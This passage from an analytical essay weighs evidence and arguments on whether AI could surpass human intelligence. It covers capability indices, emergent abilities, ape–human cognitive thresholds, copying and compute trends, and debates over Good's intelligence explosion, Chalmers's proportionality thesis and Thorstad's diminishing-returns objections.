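A long time horizon also does not show that a model is better than people. People complete projects that take years, and a 16-hour horizon is only two working days.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also publishes a capabilities index that combines many tests into one number. Developers don't all report results on the same tests, and older tests become too easy for new models, so a simple average would be misleading. The index deals with this much as an examiner might compare students who sat different papers, by using the papers that some of them had in common. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a* for each test, so as to fit the known scores as closely as possible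 to

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If one model scores 50% on an easy test and another scores 50% on a hard one, the second model is rated higher, even if neither took the other's test.

The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The index therefore has no natural zero and is at best an interval scale. Epoch fixed its numbers by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, just as Celsius fixed his with the freezing and boiling points of water. A model at 165 is 15 points above GPT-5, but that doesn't make it 10% more capable. If Epoch had set the two reference models at 30 and 50, the same model would have scored 65, which is 30% higher than GPT-5's score.

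The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This is reasonably accurate when models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, as models built by similar methods often do. It works badly for a system like A, with scores of 90, 90 and 20, because the formula can only treat the 20 as an error in the fit. The choice of tests also determines how much each ability counts. If half the tests are about programming, the index will show a model's improvement at programming as general progress. The index also leaves out abilities that nobody has made into a test, because it uses tests that developers compete on.

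### Scales built from task demands

Another approach keeps the abilities separate. Oldenburg and colleagues describe the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo's work as the most comprehensive attempt to measure animals, people and machines by the tasks they can do, however they do them. In 2025 he and his colleagues published a set of 18 scales for language models, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. A written guide defines the levels of each scale by what a task must involve, and a language model uses it to rate each test question on every scale.

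Researchers then measure how a model's success rate falls as questions demand more of one ability. The model's level of that ability is the demand at which it succeeds about half the time, when the other demands are no higher. For example, a question about a rare disease might require level 4 knowledge but only level 2 reasoning. A model with level 5 reasoning and level 3 knowledge would probably get it wrong, and the scales, unlike an average score, would show why. Researchers can also use the scales to predict how the model will do on questions it hasn't yet been given.

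These predictions are limited by the guide, which lists what makes a task hard as people understand it. Some models miscount coloured dots but recognise silhouettes as well as people do, which suggests that some tasks may be hard for machines for reasons that no such list contains. A superiority claim also needs levels at the top of the scales for tasks that no human can do. It is easy to describe a task that a child can do, or one that only a specialist can do, but much harder to define these higher levels.

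Even a perfect set of scales would produce a separate score for each ability. A machine ahead of people on all 18 scales would be superior across that list of abilities, but if it were ahead on 15 and behind on 3, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each ability before ranking it overall.

### Whether superintelligence is a coherent concept

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence as a single quantity. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, a basketball strategy is clever if the team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI will bring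 no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence, so he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If the brain is a kind of computer, such a machine is possible in principle. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, with thousands of copies working together. He thought anyone would call the result superintelligent.

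Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was stubborn about quantum physics, and his proposal for world peace was a world government. Pinker argued that speed would only produce such opinions sooner. It also would not help much in searching the enormous space of possible theories, where success depends on knowing where to look, and experiments would take just as long. Aaronson answered that his imaginary machine was a copy of Einstein, so it already had Einstein's talent for knowing where to look, and it was also faster.

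Sarah Constantin raised a different objection. Pinker has long defended *g*, the general factor of human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is a statistical measure of this shared variation. It accounts for much of the difference between people's scores and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. Constantin asked why, if *g* measures something real, it wouldn't make sense to imagine more of it than any human has had.

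In a second post, Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among humans, within the narrow human range. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines also tend to have better sound systems, he said, but that doesn't explain how an engine works, and it makes no sense to extrapolate the rating to a supercar. If superintelligence meant an extremely high IQ score, he added, it would have existed since the 1970s, when short programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

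Pinker is right about *g*, which exists because abilities are correlated in people, whose brains are all built on much the same plan. His digit-recalling programs show that abilities need not be correlated in machines, so we could not tell from a score far beyond the human range which abilities a machine had. Constantin's argument gives some reason to think that human abilities share a common cause, and perhaps that a brain with more of that cause would be cleverer, but it doesn't provide a scale for measuring a machine that works differently.

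But Aaronson's example doesn't need *g*. A sped-up Einstein can do anything Einstein could, since a fast mind can always wait, and it can also meet deadlines he would have missed. It dominates him, so it counts as superior under any positive weights. Pinker's remarks about world government don't affect that comparison, but they do show that the example proves less than Aaronson wanted, because a fast Einstein wouldn't dominate the many people who had better political judgement. The supporting cast therefore matters, since a group that included a fast copy of the best person in every field, and knew whom to ask, would come much closer to dominating humanity.

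In the second post, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could define and recognise but no real physiology produces. Aaronson pointed out that this is a different objection. A concept that people could recognise in practice is coherent, and whether anything real will ever fit it is a question about physics and engineering. As a test, he suggested a machine that exceeded von Neumann in understanding as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He saw no reason to think the human brain was near the physical limit, since the birth canal and energy supply had restricted its size, and evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory.

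Aaronson's argument about coherence succeeds, at least for superiority in speed and numbers. His von Neumann test is less secure because it requires two gaps in understanding to be equal. Comparing the gaps would take an interval scale, and nobody has a scale of understanding that extends beyond von Neumann. People might still recognise such a machine by what it did. If it regularly solved problems that had defeated every mathematician, they would know it was better than them at mathematics, but not how much better.

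## When a difference of degree produces a difference in kind

A large difference in degree sometimes produces a difference in kind, but its size alone doesn't guarantee one. Some people who accept the superiority claim use it to argue for the difference claim, reasoning that if machines exceed us by enough, their minds will also differ from ours in kind.

A difference of degree can produce a difference in kind when it crosses a threshold. A rocket that reaches 5 kilometres a second falls back to Earth, but one that reaches 8 can stay in orbit, because the speed needed for orbit lies between the two. A car has no such threshold, and doubling its speed just halves the journey time. Superiority in degree would make machines different in kind from human minds only if a similar threshold lay between them.

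### Where thresholds come from

Some tasks have a threshold. Someone who remembers only nine digits of a ten-digit phone number can't make the call, so a slightly better memory can be the difference between failing and succeeding.

A new ability may also appear only when an existing capacity, such as memory, reaches a certain size. The cognitive scientists Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, give the example of the sequence ABAB. Neither AB nor ABA shows that a pair is repeating, so an animal that can hold only three items in mind cannot notice the pattern. An animal that can hold four may notice it and learn a rule that it can then apply to CDCD and to sequences it has never met.

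In other cases, more speed or memory removes a limit. Suppose a computer needs 30 hours to work out tomorrow's weather. Its forecast comes too late to be useful, but a computer twice as fast finishes with nine hours to spare. Both run the same program and work the same way, but only the faster one can forecast tomorrow's weather in practice. Extra speed doesn't help if time was never the obstacle, as with Vinge's sped-up dog.

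Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers that check strings of symbols. A computer whose memory grows too slowly as the strings get longer can recognise only patterns that a fixed amount of memory could handle. It can check that *a*s and *b*s alternate, but not that a string contains equally many of each, because that requires a count with no upper limit. The theorem shows that more memory can change which problems a computer can solve at all. It applies only loosely to brains, because every brain has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking apes and unaided humans are in the same class. With paper, people have a memory that can grow with the task.

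Crossing a threshold always changes what a mind can do, but it does not necessarily widen the range of concepts the mind can understand. If the universality argument is right, no threshold above the human level widens that range.

### Darwin and the discontinuity between apes and humans

People who think there are more thresholds of intelligence beyond the human level usually cite the ones that separate us from other animals. Apes have brains much like ours, yet no ape will ever do algebra, so perhaps a machine with a similar lead over us would do things we never could.

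Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and other animals was "one of degree and not of kind". But he also called the difference "enormous", in a passage that the psychologist Penn quotes in *why are we so odd?* (2011).

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that human and animal minds differ in kind, contrary to Darwin's view. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as whether two objects look alike. But they think only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds look nothing like dogs.

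Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. Shown the pair AA, they choose BB over CD, and shown EF, they choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could do this by judging how varied each display looks, without any concept of sameness. They cite an experiment in which two baboons and two people matched displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did as well as before. The baboons still recognised "same" but fell to chance on "different", as expected if they were judging variety. Measured by entropy, 16 different icons have 4 bits of variety and two different icons have only 1, while identical icons have none however many there are. Two baboons are a tiny sample, but Penn and colleagues also cite similar results for pigeons.

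Other researchers dispute what the gap means. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals may lack the early experiences that lead to relational thought, and might reason better if people provided those experiences. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of our closest relatives. If other early humans were still alive, we might see a series of small steps instead, so a wide gap between surviving species is not evidence of a threshold.

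Cantlon and Piantadosi offer a way to reconcile Darwin with his critics. They argue that humans evolved a greater general capacity to store information and pass it between mental systems, and that this difference in degree produced differences in kind. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four parts, so seeing it requires holding four items in memory.

Their evidence is that apes lag on very simple tasks as well as on distinctively human ones. In one task, the subject has to pick the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, while children aged three to five took 203. In another study, a child and a bonobo had similar experience of language from infancy. The bonobo could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", so he had grasped some grammar, but he had trouble with "give the peas and the sweet potatoes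 to Kelly", which requires remembering more. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15.

The number of items an animal can remember can't be the whole explanation. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that after a year of practice, chimpanzees could recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, yet apes typically fail at relations with four parts. Perhaps the difference depends on how well a mind combines the items it holds. Cantlon and Piantadosi include this ability in what they call capacity, but it is harder to measure than the number of items.

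The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Penn and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in the *degree* to which humans and animals approximate a system that manipulates symbols, and they accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. Elmore notes in a conference abstract that Darwin claimed human minds could not have evolved by natural selection if they were discontinuous with animal minds. That claim is false if gradual changes can carry a species across a threshold, in which case someone can accept both evolution and the discontinuity. The two sides still disagree about what caused the gap. Penn and colleagues think humans acquired a new way of representing relations, whereas Cantlon and Piantadosi think more capacity was enough.

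### A scaled-up primate brain

Counts of brain cells mostly favour the second view. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the expected share of those neurons in the cerebral cortex. It stands out only in its total number of neurons, which is higher than in any other primate. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas or orangutans.

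But the total number of neurons alone doesn't determine intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human's. About 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The researchers suggest that this concentration may reflect specialisation for sensing and movement.

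*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* also calls the human brain "more or less" a scaled-up version of another primate's, but points out that not every part grew in proportion. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that reorganisation mattered at least as much as size. Cell counts can't rule this out, because two brains with the same number of neurons in each region could still be wired differently.

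### What the comparison shows about machines

If the human brain is mainly a larger primate brain, then more of the same can make an enormous difference, so a machine's advantages can't be dismissed just because they are quantitative. But a machine with three times our capacity wouldn't necessarily be as far beyond us as we are beyond gorillas. Once a rocket is fast enough to reach orbit, a little more speed doesn't make a comparable difference. A single comparison between species can't show whether there is another threshold for intelligence, or where it would be.

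Brains are also only part of what separates us from apes. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the biologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human brilliance comes from information shared across communities and generations. Penn and colleagues quote a stronger version from Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, who think a child who grew up alone on a desert island would reason only a little differently from other great apes. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, a reply to Penn and colleagues, Lupyan asks whether external symbol systems produce the discontinuity.

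Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because apes brought up with human language do not think like humans. A plausible account is that a larger capacity let our ancestors learn from one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate, and this knowledge then produced much of the remaining difference. In that case, most of the gap between a physicist and a chimpanzee comes from thousands of years of other people's work, and explaining it by comparing their brains greatly exaggerates what the extra neurons did on their own.

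This makes the comparison between apes and humans a poor guide to machines. Language models learn from human writing, so they begin with much of what culture gave us, and making them larger will not provide the same benefit a second time. They might gain something different if, for example, thousands of copies could share everything any of them learned. But that argument would be about copying and communication, and the history of apes does little to support it.

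### Whether anyone could draw the line in advance

In one online debate about superintelligence, a participant defended a version of the universality argument, claiming that humans are already universal learners and that the jump from apes to humans was the last of its kind.

Another participant asked how anyone could have recognized human language as a difference in kind before seeing its results. It might have looked like slightly better ape communication to an observer a few hundred thousand years ago. A third participant asked whether a chimpanzee comparing itself with an ant could have used the same reasoning to conclude that nothing lay above chimpanzees. These replies show that a mind's confidence that it has passed the last threshold is weak evidence that it has, though they don't prove that another threshold exists.

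Another challenge was to say at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner. If there is a sharp line, its defenders should be able to say roughly where it falls among people. If universality comes in degrees, a machine might have more of it than anyone alive. The defenders' best answer is probably that nearly everybody has crossed the line and people differ only in how long they need to learn, but nobody has tested whether unlimited time would remove the differences between them.

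People can sometimes identify a threshold in advance. Physicists calculated the speed needed for orbit long before anyone built a rocket that could reach it, and the four-item limit follows from the pattern ABAB. Both predictions depend on knowing what the task requires and how the quantity helps to meet that requirement. Nobody knows this about scientific discovery, let alone about intelligence in general. Language models provide a partial test, because researchers can train them at many sizes and see whether new abilities appear suddenly.

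### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) claimed that a difference of degree in model size can produce a difference in kind. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On some tasks, such as arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose sharply at a certain size.

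Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump usually comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right independently with probability *p*. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 10 | Whole answer right |
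|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, but in the last column most of the improvement comes after the model is already getting nine steps in ten right. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will probably get nothing right on 100 questions, so it appears to have no ability.

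Multiple-choice tests have the same effect when the marker looks only at the option the model rates most likely. On a question with two options, a model's mark goes from 0 to 1 when the probability it gives the correct option rises from 49% to 51%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they marked each sum by the number of wrong digits instead of by whether the whole answer was right, scores for the same answers improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under only two all-or-nothing ways of marking.

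The jump may still matter to someone who needs the whole answer. A bank can't use a total with one wrong digit, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For these users, a model that improves from 50% to 99% accuracy per step goes from useless to mostly reliable, even if that improvement was smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues' reply undermines the claim that such jumps are unpredictable, because anyone who had tracked accuracy per step could have predicted this one.

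The forecast would be rough, though, because steps are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit. Suppose a model is right on 90% of steps because it gets everything right in nine attempts out of ten and everything wrong in the tenth. Its success rate on whole answers is then 90%, not the 35% the formula predicts. A model that corrects its mistakes could also do better than the formula predicts.

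### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On two multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This remained true when the researchers scored the models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can change by any amount. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that rising from below a baseline to above it can matter in practice even if the measure is continuous.

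Later work looks for changes during a single model's training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sudden abilities to attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier words to use. It describes earlier experiments in which a model made no progress on a task until it learned to attend to the right places, then improved rapidly. Researchers could make the improvement come sooner by altering the attention directly. These experiments are good evidence of a real change inside the model because they identify what changed.

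These results are about training time, whereas the 2022 claim was about model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* also finds that models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, may or may not acquire an ability. A larger model might therefore only be more likely to acquire it, with no exact size at which it appears. The paper also discusses a hypothesis for why overall progress still looks smooth. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, the total will rise steadily.

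The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives a continuous score, separate results for easy and hard questions, and different prompts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models became sharply better at adding large numbers when people asked them to work step by step. Writing out the steps probably helped the models much as working on paper helps a person.

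A jump that comes from a new mechanism changes how the model works inside, but if the jump comes from all-or-nothing marking, the only difference is in what the model can be relied on to do. Neither kind of jump has yet given a model an idea that people cannot grasp, since the abilities in these studies, such as addition, are ones people already have.

Researchers do not yet know how well they can predict such jumps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict when during training an ability will appear. Its method raised no false alarms in 18 training runs in which the researchers had made the ability impossible to learn. That is promising, but a method with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would still raise none in 18 runs about 5% of the time. The researchers also had to define each ability before they could forecast it, so the method could not predict one that nobody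 had thought to look for.

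## Evidence that machines would exceed human intelligence

People usually give one of three reasons for expecting machines to overtake humans: computers have advantages over brains in speed, memory and ease of copying; intelligent machines could design better ones; and machines already outperform people in some fields. Evidence for a small lead over humans is not necessarily evidence for a large one. A machine might be slightly better than the best human, better than a large organisation, or close to the limits that physics imposes.

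### How high to set the bar

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set an unusually high bar for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they include Legg and Hutter, who devised the universal measure of intelligence. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a rough illustration, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should finish perhaps ten times sooner. With 30,000 experts, that means more than 300,000 person-years of work in about a year.

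The experts in this comparison may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Otherwise the human standard would rise with every new tool, and people could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

Bostrom's definitions compare a machine with individual humans, so a system could pass his test long before it passed this one. Genewein and colleagues add that a system that only matched experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a superintelligence too. It might only equal a leading physicist at physics, but it would outperform her at law, medicine and nearly everything else.

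### Advantages of computers over brains

Engineers have an AI's complete program and can run it on any sufficiently powerful computer. Genewein and colleagues derive six advantages from this, all of which grow as computers improve. The last column of the table shows whether each advantage mainly affects speed, the number of minds at work, or the quality of their results.

| Advantage | Example | Main effect |
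|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | A language model can take in several books in seconds | Speed |
| Faster internal processing | More computing lets a system do more steps in the same time | Speed |
| Larger memory | Current models have memorised large parts of the internet | Possibly quality |
| Moving between computers | A system can switch to better hardware, perhaps while running | Speed |
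| Exact copying | A copy has the original's memories as well as its program | Number |
| Sharing experience | Many copies can learn from what each one has done | Possibly quality |

A larger memory could improve results because some discoveries depend on connecting two distant facts. A lawyer who reads 50,000 pages of evidence may have forgotten the first witness by the time she reaches the last, while a machine that held all the pages in memory could detect a contradiction between their testimonies.

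Sharing experience could have a bigger effect. If a million copies each worked for one day and pooled what they had learned, every copy could start the next day with over 2,700 years of experience. But Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's actions is not always enough to learn how to act. For example, a record of a doctor's prescription may leave out what she noticed about the patient that made the drug the right choice.

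Faster input and output might even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by N. Lawrence that people take in and pass on information very slowly compared with how much their brains process, which forces them to form compact, general ideas. A machine without that restriction may never need to form such ideas. Machines acquire many human ideas by learning from human writing, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

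### How far copying could go

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the amount of computing available after allowing for better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. They multiply three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms need only about a third of the computing to get the same result. Ten more years of this growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Developers could then run more copies of each AI running today than there are people on Earth. Even if spending stopped growing, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 after ten years.

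If a human-level machine were built, these trends would soon allow millions of copies to run at many times human speed. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy was cleverer than a person. But they compare a human-level machine with the median person and a superintelligence with a large group of experts. Thirty thousand average adults could not simply take over the work of 30,000 physicists. Copying alone doesn't close that gap, although fast copies could use some of their extra time to study.

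Identical copies may also work together poorly. Human organisations succeed partly because they divide up work and partly because their members have different skills and ideas. Copies can certainly divide up work, but it is an open question how much near-identical systems would gain from working together, and on which tasks large groups help.

On some problems, more computing power barely helps without a better method. Suppose a program guesses a password of lowercase letters by trying every combination. Each extra letter multiplies the work by 26, so a computer 10 billion times as powerful could crack passwords only about seven letters longer in the same time.

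The trends may not last either. High-quality human text could run out later this decade, and investors, chip factories and power stations may be unable to keep up. Today's large neural networks may also prove to be the wrong design. Genewein and colleagues list a possible remedy for each problem, such as training on data that AI systems generate themselves, but don't claim to know which will work.

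### Good's argument in steps

The best-known argument that machines would go far beyond us is a short paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can.
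4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. But the first step defines a machine that is already far more intelligent than humans, so Good's argument can't show how a machine would overtake them.

The fourth step needs support, and Chalmers argues for it as follows. If people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than the best machine they could design. So it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. This argument shows at most that each machine could be better than the last, not by how much. Improvements can go on forever without adding up to much, just as someone who always walks half the remaining distance to a door never reaches it.

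### Chalmers's step beyond the human level

Chalmers's argument that AI would surpass human intelligence relies on an extension premise, that people who can build a human-level AI will soon be able to build a slightly better one. He supports it with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because parents can't get cleverer children just by getting better at reproduction. Machine learning, artificial evolution and ordinary programming seem much easier to extend. Even if the first human-level AI were a brain emulation, which may not be extendible, it could help researchers find an extendible method.

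Chalmers finds it implausible that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that we can create intelligence up to our own level but no higher. It would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

A less coincidental reason current methods might stall near the human level is that the systems learn mostly from humans. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine training a modern language model on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Similarly, a model that learns today's concepts may be unable to go beyond them.

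This thought experiment compares one model with the whole history of physics. No single person who had read only those texts would have reached general relativity either. That took generations of people inventing new mathematics and checking their ideas against observations. In a fairer comparison, many models would run experiments and learn from each other's results over a long period. Nobody knows how that would turn out. AlphaZero became better than any human at chess without studying human games, which shows that the barrier does not apply to every learning system. But the rules of chess immediately determine who has won, and scientists rarely get such clear results from experiments.

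### Whether each gain makes the next one easier

Chalmers's argument that machines would go from slightly above the human level to far above it depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent system is always proportionately better at designing other intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

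A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *I*<sub>*n*</sub> be the intelligence of generation *n*, *g*<sub>*n*</sub> the fraction by which the next generation improves on it, and *r* the size of each gain compared with the previous one:

*I*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *I*<sub>*n*</sub>(1 + *g*<sub>*n*</sub>)

*g*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *r* × *g*<sub>*n*</sub>

Each gain makes the next one harder if *r* is below 1 and easier if it is above 1. The table starts with an intelligence of 1 and a first gain of 10%.

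| Value of *r* | First three gains | After 10 generations | After 20 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 1.88 | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.59 | 6.73 | None |
| 1.1 | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | 4.36 | 134 | None |

All four cases produce a machine better than its designers, but only the last two produce an explosion. It would be very hard to tell early on which case applied. After three generations, intelligence would be 1.30 if *r* were 0.9, 1.33 if it were 1, and 1.37 if it were 1.1. An ordinary measurement error could hide the difference between a process that soon levels off and one that never stops.

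The model also assumes a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something, and nobody has developed one. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. He offers a version that avoids the word "intelligence" and instead requires a specific ability, such as programming, that lets a system create successors with more of that ability. Programming ability might then explode, but whether scientific or diplomatic skill rose with it would depend on how closely these abilities are connected in machines.

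The model measures progress in generations rather than years. Suppose the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because the designers run on faster computers. The total then stays under four years, however many generations there are, until physical limits intervene. But if the first generation takes one year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, perhaps because the experiments keep getting bigger, ten generations take 1,023 years. Chalmers points out that an explosion in speed and an explosion in intelligence could each happen without the other.

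### Evidence for diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent. In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Rapid growth often slows before it gets that far. In 1960, world population was growing faster and faster, and one model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

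Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over 40 new approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so only because companies devoted far more people and money to it. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond. People catch the easiest fish first, and the rest are harder for anyone to catch, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem.

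Genewein and colleagues reply that adding more artificial researchers could make up for the loss. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years and costs a great deal, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year. This is a strong reply for the thinking part of research, though the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. It is also slightly circular, because part of the tenfold growth comes from better algorithms, and finding those is the kind of research that may get harder.

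Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers make nine tenths of a program almost instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the program becomes at most ten times faster.

He also objects that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear growth in performance. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. For chess and Go, though, "linear" depends on the scale. The survey used Elo ratings, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above can expect to score a hundred. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio. The survey does show that chess programs needed far more computing for each extra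 rating point, but it can't show that intelligence grew linearly.

The same problem affects people on the other side who treat growth in computing as growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad notes that if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He mentions that one way to make such claims precise is to use François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. It is hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more efficient at acquiring new skills.

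Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Both replies seem right. Chalmers falls back on the more modest claim that, even with diminishing returns, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

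Thorstad's objections are much stronger against a thousandfold increase than against a small one. He acknowledges that diminishing returns may not be a serious threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. In the model above, a machine exceeds its designers even when *r* is 0.5.

### AI's contribution to AI research

AI systems already help build their successors. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose and improve programs. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly, and better circuits for chips in production. Genewein and colleagues also say that AI speeds up programming for researchers, and they consider it plausible that models which reason at length already produce useful training data for later models. But they say the automation of AI research has only just begun.

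Much of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products, and most of Genewein's colleagues work for the company that built AlphaEvolve. Outsiders cannot easily check how much time a system saved inside a laboratory. Faster programming also speeds up only part of research. If programming takes 40% of a project's time, doing it instantly would make the whole project about 1.7 times as fast.

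None of these results gives an estimate of *r*. To get one, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, over several generations, and separate this from the effects of bigger budgets. Genewein and colleagues call for such measurements and note that there is no historical precedent to base a forecast on.

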